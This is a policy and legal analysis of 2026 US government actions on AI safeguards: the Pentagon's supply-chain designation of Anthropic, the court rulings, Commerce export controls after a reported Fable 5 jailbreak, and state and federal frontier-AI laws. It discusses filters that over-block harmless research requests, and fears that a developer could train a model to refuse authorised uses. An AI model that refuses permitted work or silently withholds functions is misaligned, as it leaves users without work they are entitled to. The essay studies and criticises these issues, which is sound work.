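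Protection from liability would also change how a developer sets its filters. At present, a developer may have to pay for some of the harm from requests it wrongly allows. If certification removed that risk, the developer would have less reason to block doubtful requests. To make up for this, the certifier's standard would need to specify how many harmful requests a filter must catch, since a general promise to take care would be a poor replacement for the threat of a lawsuit.

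The bargain does nothing for people whose harmless requests a filter blocks. A biologist who loses a week to false positives generally has no tort claim against the developer, so the developer needs no legal protection from her and gains nothing by treating her better. A government could correct this by requiring certifiers to test filters on ordinary research questions too, and to refuse a certificate to any company that blocks far more of them than a comparably safe competitor.

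## When the executive orders a safeguard dropped or tightened

In 2026 the US executive branch twice overrode Anthropic's choice of safeguards, in opposite directions. In February the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the department excluded the company from its supply chain. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone reported a way to bypass the safeguards, and Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter.

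### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the Defense Department's terms were looser than the public's. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the department used the model. The limits had not worried the department, which gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

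That autumn the department asked for a new term allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording added to all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two.

Amodei argued in emails to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. That reason makes the weapons limit prophylactic. He supported the surveillance limit partly because Claude might make errors there too, by collecting more about Americans than its user intended. But he also thought that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a disagreement with the law's standard, which a more reliable Claude would not resolve.

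The department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, recalled Anthropic's leaders suggesting that the department could call the company in real time when it needed an exception. An officer facing incoming missiles has no time for such a call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that press reports linked the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department the company had no objection to that use.

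### The supply chain designations

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

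Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. Amodei had already offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that made army boots from using Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails.

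A supply chain risk is normally the danger that someone will tamper with equipment the government buys, such as by hiding a back door in a network switch. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes that define the term differently, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
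|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won on 25 September |

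### The California rulings

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, an order that stops probably unlawful conduct until the court decides the case. She thought the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also thought the designation was probably unlawful. In the ruling, reproduced in the post *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin wrote that the department could not reasonably treat a "forthright insistence on usage restrictions" as a sign of future sabotage. Anthropic had put its limits in the contract instead of acting in secret, as a saboteur would.

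Lin (2026) wrote in the injunction order that the department did not have to use Claude and could lawfully move to another provider. The department was already switching, and MeriTalk reports that Michael said in June the move was about two-thirds complete. The government appealed on 2 April. It then asked to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

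In August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic might use hidden access to disable Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that a deployed model does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot access it. The company can only supply a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone relies on it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, leaving only its argument that it could not trust Anthropic.

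Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted this claim. On 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael's four-page memo, the only explanation on record, listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin was unconvinced, partly because the limits had been in place for two years and nobody had treated them as a threat.

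She also distinguished the government's power as a customer, which lets it end or decline a contract, from the sovereign power it needs to order other companies not to deal with somebody. The statute gave Hegseth no authority to impose such a boycott.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the department obtains AI during a military conflict.

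In September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority read the statute's words broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. Anthropic's motive was therefore irrelevant, since the definition, Katsas wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

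The majority answered the argument that deployed models do not change by saying that the department would need newer versions and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. This answer has some force, because testing could easily miss a model's tendency to refuse in a rare wartime situation. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao had called the model a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same is true of every developer's models, and developers routinely train them to refuse some requests.

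Under the majority's reading, the department could therefore treat almost any safeguard it disliked as a supply chain risk. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nobody at the agency seems to have suspected malice. Yet the company had controlled what its product did and declined to provide a function, which is close to what the majority thought the statute covers.

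Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, not the open enforcement of a contract term, because the word appears in a list with "sabotage". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

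The majority accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a "granular inquiry" into every use of Claude. Prophylactic rules are usually defended on the same ground, and this one covered harmless uses such as summarising documents. The department might instead have kept Claude for office work and bought another model for weapons. In the California case, Lin found nothing in the record about what less intrusive measures the department had considered.

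The courts also disagreed about whether the department could act before hearing from Anthropic. Lin found no urgency that justified it. The D.C. Circuit held that the department could hear from Anthropic afterward, and that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since responded and lost. But the department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which suggests it could have waited a week or two for a reply.

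On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority because it tied the designation to the term, but the memo's repeated complaints about the company's public statements support Lin. This disagreement matters less for safeguards than it might seem. If the majority is right about the motive, the First Amendment protected Anthropic's arguments for its limits but not the limits themselves.

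Both rulings can stand, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The department may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the wider boycott is unlawful unless a higher court disagrees. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse wrote that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

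### A voluntary framework

While these cases were under way, the White House prepared a much milder policy for the release of new models, but it nearly failed. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) says Trump called off a signing ceremony in May about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had phoned that morning, reportedly to pass on worries that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

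On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. Participating developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models.

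The agencies had 60 days, until the start of August, to design the framework, so it was not yet due when Commerce acted ten days after the signing.

### The Commerce Department's letter

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a confidential letter that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The government had learned of a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

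Anthropic argues that the bypass stayed within the safety margin, but this is debatable because the reported behaviour included writing an exploit. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The government's view is harder to set out because its letter gave little explanation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, without explaining which such uses the models made possible. Still, officials had a reasonable case for acting on 12 June. Someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model that, without them, was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the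 most skilled people. Nobody could be sure at once how much further the bypass might go, and the company had an obvious interest in calling it minor. This justifies suspending access while someone checks, but the justification weakens once tests show that other models can do the same things.

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also produced more false positives during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier resists others. If any attacker could have got the same help from an older model, the change did little to hinder attackers but still interrupted programmers more often. Anthropic's account also doesn't include any standard that the classifier had to meet before the government would lift the controls.

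### Whether using a model is an export

US export rules cover sending technology abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", which means releasing technology to a foreign national inside the country, for example by handing controlled blueprints to a Brazilian colleague in Texas. The Commerce Department relied on both.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that using Fable 5 probably involves no release of technology. A user sends text and gets text back without ever seeing the model's weights or code. In 2016 the export bureau explained that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The rules have also treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope.

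Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, a method called distillation that Anthropic itself has often warned about. The essay responds that deemed exports include source code, which programmers write and read, but exclude object code, the version that computers run, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for AI models when it does not matter for ordinary software.

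The letter was also much broader than the rule it cited, which concerns military intelligence in particular countries. The letter covered every foreign national, so a Canadian nurse needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Commerce also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision suits the purpose better, but it does not establish that access is an export either.

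Other legal routes look no easier. In May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the export-control list. The main sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item, and answers are clearly released to users. But the letter covered the models as a whole and listed no such items. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

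Nationality is also a poor proxy for danger. A working bypass is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, and most foreign users presumably had no dangerous purpose. Commerce seems to have restricted foreigners because export law gave it a possible way to do so, not because they were the source of the risk. The distinction made no difference because Anthropic shut out all users, including the people who used Fable 5 to repair software.

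Executive Order 14409 did not forbid any of this. Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorises, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. But a developer who read in early June that the government wanted no licensing system would not have expected to need a licence ten days later.

### The case for acting fast

The executive can act within hours, and sometimes it should. An attacker who learns of a serious bypass could do most of the damage in the first few days. A public hearing might publicize the weakness, and officials may have intelligence that they cannot disclose. A mistaken suspension is also easier to reverse than an attack. Fable 5's users lost access for less than three weeks, though that is a long time for a security team during an emergency.

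Frazier and Rozenshtein agree that the government needs to be able to respond, but they want it to prepare a process in advance. On 26 May, 17 days before the Commerce letter, they warned that without one the country would have to rely on whatever a White House under intense political pressure could put together, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

Congress could set rules in advance for what evidence justifies a suspension, how long it lasts without renewal, and what ends it. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act are an attempt to do so. Developers including Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun working on part of the evidence by drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others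 could find or obtain it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on the first of these, and officials with such a scale might have asked for a repair without cutting off access. But the companies drafting the scale also make the models it would rate, so the government would need to do its own scoring and have testers ready before the next report arrives.

### What could justify one intervention and not the other

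A customer may decline a product, even for a bad reason. Suppose an army base hires a caterer that refuses to serve alcohol. The army can hire a different caterer, but it has no right to forbid its tyre supplier from using the first one for an office party. The Defense Department could likewise stop buying Claude, and Lin never suggested otherwise, but Hegseth's boycott also barred the department's contractors from doing business with Anthropic outside their military work.

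The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is a harder case. It covers the department's own systems and its contractors' work on them, so its direct effect is fairly close to a customer's refusal. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a good case that the department faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to put an American company in a legal category that Congress created using words like "sabotage". The label also gives other suppliers a reason to drop their own safeguards.

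A sovereign, by contrast, can set a minimum that every supplier must meet, to protect people who never chose the product. The June intervention fits this principle better than the February one because it concerned a safeguard that officials thought too weak. But a sovereign needs legal authority, evidence of danger and a rule that treats comparable products alike. Commerce's legal authority was doubtful. Commerce also singled out one company's models, although every other model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. It could fairly reply that the bypass might have led to more dangerous abilities that those other models lacked.

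Neither power obviously includes punishing a supplier for stricter terms. If Anthropic is too cautious, the burden falls mainly on its customer, and this customer had alternatives. Hegseth told the company that the department had "many other vendors to choose from". The argument would change if there were no other vendor, or if every leading developer refused the same uses. A few executives would then be deciding which lawful actions an elected government's armed forces could take, and many people who support these limits would dislike that arrangement. The government could respond by openly claiming a power to compel supply, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. It would then have to argue that the military needed Claude, which is difficult to do while calling Claude a security risk.

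An order to drop or tighten a safeguard can be judged by what problem it solves and whether it ends when the problem does. The June controls ended soon after Anthropic fixed the reported bypass. In February the department disliked Anthropic's terms, and it could have solved that problem by accepting the company's offer to help it move to another supplier. Someone could consistently defend both interventions by arguing that elected officials should have the last word on national security, but that argument is less useful because it would support any safeguard the executive preferred, strict or lax, and doesn't distinguish a justified order from a vindictive one.

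## Statutes and regulators that set or limit safeguards

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied on export rules poorly suited to the purpose. No federal statute set out when the government could suspend an AI model or what the developer would have to do to have the suspension lifted. State legislatures had already begun to write laws for AI developers, and members of Congress have since proposed more. Nearly all of these laws and proposals govern how developers choose their safeguards and what they disclose, but let developers decide how broadly a filter blocks.

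### A principle, a detailed rule or a plan

A legislature that wants restaurants to serve safe food could order them to do so. This is regulation by principle, and it works like a standard in Kaplow's sense, since a judge decides afterwards whether the cook was careful enough. The legislature could instead write a detailed rule, such as a requirement to keep fridges below 5°C. Or it could require each restaurant to write, publish and follow a hygiene plan.

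The cook decides in the plan how cautious to be, and the inspector checks only whether the kitchen follows the plan. A restaurant can therefore follow a poor plan perfectly and still make people ill.

California, New York and Illinois all require AI developers to produce plans called frontier frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the three statutes, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because prescriptive rules can't keep up with changes in the technology. Fable 5's biology filter supports this argument. A statute that copied the filter's blocked topics in June would have been out of date by August, when Anthropic stopped blocking questions about symptoms and coursework.

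But this argument counts only against detailed rules, because a principle such as "keep the risk acceptably low" does not go out of date when a classifier improves. A legislature that requires only plans needs another reason for doing so, such as that officials cannot yet judge whether a developer has met such a principle.

### What California leaves to developers

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

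Such a developer must write a frontier framework, publish it and comply with it. According to the statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its measures against catastrophic risk, its use of outside testers and the risks from its own internal use of a model. The statute does not set the thresholds or specify how well the measures must work. No official approves a framework before it takes effect, and the statute gives nobody the power to reject one for being too weak.

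If a developer breaks its own framework, however, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises that its biology filter will catch 99% of a fixed set of harmful requests, and another promises "appropriate safeguards". If both filters catch 97%, only the first developer has clearly broken the law. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague promise can be truthful.

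Under SB 53, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can make the change before explaining it. It needs nobody's agreement. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the statute does not define "material modification". Even a broad definition would miss many changes to safety margins. For example, Anthropic's policy does not specify how broad its biology filter must be, so the company could narrow the filter in August without altering the policy. SB 53 also requires a report with each new or substantially modified model, covering general restrictions on its use and the results of risk assessments, but retraining a separate classifier may not count as modifying the model.

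Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of the statute, SB 53, writes into law what large companies already claimed to do. The law still penalizes a company for breaking a promise it hasn't openly changed, but it doesn't stop the company from changing the promise.

SB 53 goes further in protecting employees who work on these risks. They may go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They do not have to show that the company broke a rule. A researcher who thinks the chief executive followed every step and still reached the wrong conclusion can therefore still report the danger.

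The Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a military contract required a developer to keep a safeguard secret, for instance, the duty to publish it would presumably not apply, and Californians might then know least about the models with the most dangerous uses.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first tried to go further than California. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, having already agreed with legislators to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).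 The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced most of the text with California's approach and removed the ban on releases.

Hochul's objection is a common one to regulation by principle. A developer facing a ban on "unreasonable" risk has to guess what a court will later find unreasonable. It may respond with a very wide filter, which helps nobody if a narrower one would have satisfied the court. New York could have answered the objection by making the ban more specific, but it chose to leave the decision about release to developers.

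The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires frameworks to describe the developer's practices "in detail", which California's law does not. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. Large developers may not run a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so officials can use it to find out who is responsible for a model but not whether the model is safe.

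New York's more important addition is a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will carry out the Act. The department can also write further rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that these can add reporting or publication duties. If that power extends far enough, the department could make developers disclose what share of harmful requests a filter caught before and after they loosened it. It could do so without a new statute and without choosing the filter itself. Anthropic did not publish those figures for its biology filter.

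Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its main novelty as a requirement that developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted California law does not require them.

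A compliance audit checks a company against a standard the company wrote, which is the same weakness as inspecting a restaurant against its own plan. Outsiders can still learn a lot from an audit, because they otherwise cannot tell whether a company's safety committee met or whether executives overruled it. An auditor could also find that a framework is too vague to audit, which would embarrass a developer that had promised as little as possible.

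The duties these three states share do not limit how many harmless requests a developer may block. If a filter keeps sending a biologist's questions to a weaker model, she can read the developer's framework, but she cannot use these laws to get the filter changed.

### Europe's rebuttable threshold

The European Union's AI Act applies its special duties to models that pose "systemic risk". Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the Act presumes such risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. But a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

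The lower threshold covers more harmless models, but the right to rebut allows some of them to be exempted. That right makes sense for an over-inclusive rule if the party seeking the exemption holds the evidence, as a developer does about its own model. The American statutes have no similar exemption, so a heavily trained model stays covered even if it isn't very capable. Maldonado cites a projection from the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed the American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

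The Act's accompanying code of practice narrows systemic risk to weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The American definitions are based on deaths, injuries and property damage, and don't include manipulation.

Europe also makes its threshold easier to change. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend it by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the AI Act authorises. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a capability-based definition and keep it current. Capabilities are a better guide to danger than computation, but a developer cannot know them before training the model, whereas it can estimate the computation in advance.

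### A regulator that sets minimum requirements

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, after publishing a draft and taking comments, and would then review the requirements at least once a year.

The bill sorts developers into tiers by size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. The table compares the bill with the state laws. Some of the Illinois details come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

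| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, within federal minimum requirements |
| Required outside review | None | None | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit, plus a review of adequacy at least every six months for very large developers |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
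| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting and outside review rules |

The bill leaves unclear how much the Under Secretary could demand. A minimum requirement might be that every framework must state a threshold for biological capabilities. It might also cap that threshold, which would take a decision away from the developer. Rep. Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and the bill has no phrase like "reasonably designed to prevent", wording that helped the Securities and Exchange Commission defend its broad rule on takeovers. An Under Secretary who ordered a particular biology filter would probably face a lawsuit, and judges would now interpret the bill for themselves.

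The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. Higher thresholds could exempt the models that Maldonado expects to cross the current ones without being dangerous. But if a dangerous model fell below a threshold, the regulator would have to wait for Congress to lower it, and delay could do the most harm in that case.

### When mitigation counts as "acceptable"

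A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require reviewers of very large developers to judge whether safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

This test asks whether the world is better off with the model than without it, which is much less demanding than asking whether a better safeguard would prevent enough harm to justify the benefit it blocks. In the earlier invented example, 100 of a million requests are harmful, answering a harmless request provides benefit B, and answering a harmful one does harm H. If all that harm counts as catastrophic and H is 1,000 times B, the model with no filter provides 999,900B of benefit and does 100,000B of harm. It therefore passes, even though the narrow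 filter would prevent 90% of the harm and block only about 1,000 harmless requests.

If H is 10,000 times B, the model without a filter narrowly fails, because the harm rises to 1,000,000B. The narrow filter passes easily, with about 999,000B of benefit against 100,000B of harm. The wide filter would still be the better choice, since it reduces the total loss from errors from 101,000B to 60,000B, though the test doesn't require it.

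The test also lets benefits in one field offset risks in another. A model that saves programmers billions of dollars could pass with a carelessly designed biology filter, even if a good one would make the model no less useful to programmers. Congress could fix this by also asking whether any available safeguard would reduce the risk by more than it reduced the benefits.

The test also does not protect people whose harmless requests a filter blocks. Blocking all of biology would reduce a model's benefits, but a very useful model would still have enough to pass. The bill would therefore set a weak minimum for caution and no maximum.

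### Licensed verifiers and their incentives

The bill would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate.

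An IVO could not veto a release. The bill would penalise a developer that failed to hire an IVO or to answer its report, but the listed penalties do not cover a developer that answers the report and declines to follow its advice. The Under Secretary could write rules on when developers must make corrections. Without such rules, the IVO's main recourse would be a referral to the Secretary of Commerce, which it would have to make within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

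An IVO would have incentives to be both too lenient and too strict. Developers choose and pay their IVOs, so a lenient one might win more business. But the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. The safest way for an IVO to keep its licence is therefore to recommend every correction it can think of, since it would not lose the licence for recommending a filter that blocks most medical questions. The Under Secretary could balance this by also making IVOs report false positives on ordinary research questions.

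Ball's plan for private certifiers would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would protect the IVOs instead. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they could not sue one that had followed the rules. Developers would get no such protection, so they would still have a financial reason to install better safeguards than the IVO required.

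### Emergency orders

The bill's emergency powers address several complaints about the June controls. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", either completely or only for particular users or purposes, and could make the order depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. Officials worried about a cybersecurity jailbreak could suspend the model's use for cybersecurity work until the developer installed a better classifier, without restricting other users such as novelists and nurses.

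A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and could last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could then ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold one and decide. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only on new findings about the facts at that time. Every order would have to state the conditions that would end it.

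The Secretary might have struggled to justify the June controls under this bill. The relevant catastrophic risk involves giving the public help with a cyber weapon when they cannot get that help elsewhere, and Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. But nobody had finished those tests on 12 June, so a preliminary determination might have been reasonable for a few days.

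Under the bill, no court could review or pause a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A suspension as long as the June controls, which lasted 18 days, could therefore begin and end without any judge looking at the evidence. The Secretary would not have to publish the provisional order, although Congress would receive a copy within three days. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

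The reason for this is that a judge who wrongly lifts an order in a real emergency may cause a disaster. But speed matters most in the first few days, and by the fifth week officials should be able to justify the order to a court. Congress could allow review after, say, 14 days without slowing the first order.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an attempt to use export law for that purpose. The rule would not have stopped the Defense Department from excluding Anthropic in February, because the department's stated reason was distrust of a supplier. An official could also try to avoid the new procedure by citing a different reason, though a court could ask whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

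### Floors and ceilings

Federal preemption of state AI law can set a ceiling on the safeguards states may require, but that ceiling would not stop Anthropic from adopting stricter ones. The minimum wage works the same way. The federal minimum is a floor if states may set a higher one. If Congress barred them from doing so, the federal minimum would become a ceiling on what states could require, but employers could still pay more.

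The July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. In their summary, the sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate the businesses that use AI.

An earlier draft from June would have barred state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that development and deployment are hard to separate. For example, a developer does refusal training while building a model but can add a classifier just before release. Under the June draft, a state might have been free to require the classifier but not the training, even if both blocked exactly the same questions. The July bill avoids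 some of this problem by covering fewer subjects, but its ceiling does not expire.

Read literally, the July bill might not preempt a state law that ordered developers to install a particular filter, since such a law is not about disclosure, audits or incident reports. It would be strange if states could dictate a developer's safeguards but could not ask the developer to describe them. A court might avoid this result by citing another clause, which protects state rules for businesses that use AI only if those rules put no duties on developers concerning training, evaluation or release.

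The ban on state duties would take effect immediately, but developers would have up to a year to publish their first federal frameworks. If the ban covers existing state laws, as the sponsors intend, it might leave no developer legally bound by a framework in the meantime. Congress could easily avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

Supporters of a single standard think it can still be enforced well. The Office of Lori Trahan (2026) argued for the June draft by saying that state attorneys general would help enforce it, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The July bill keeps that arrangement. State enforcement helps if the federal government neglects to enforce the rules, but not if the rules are too weak, since every attorney general would be enforcing the same ones.

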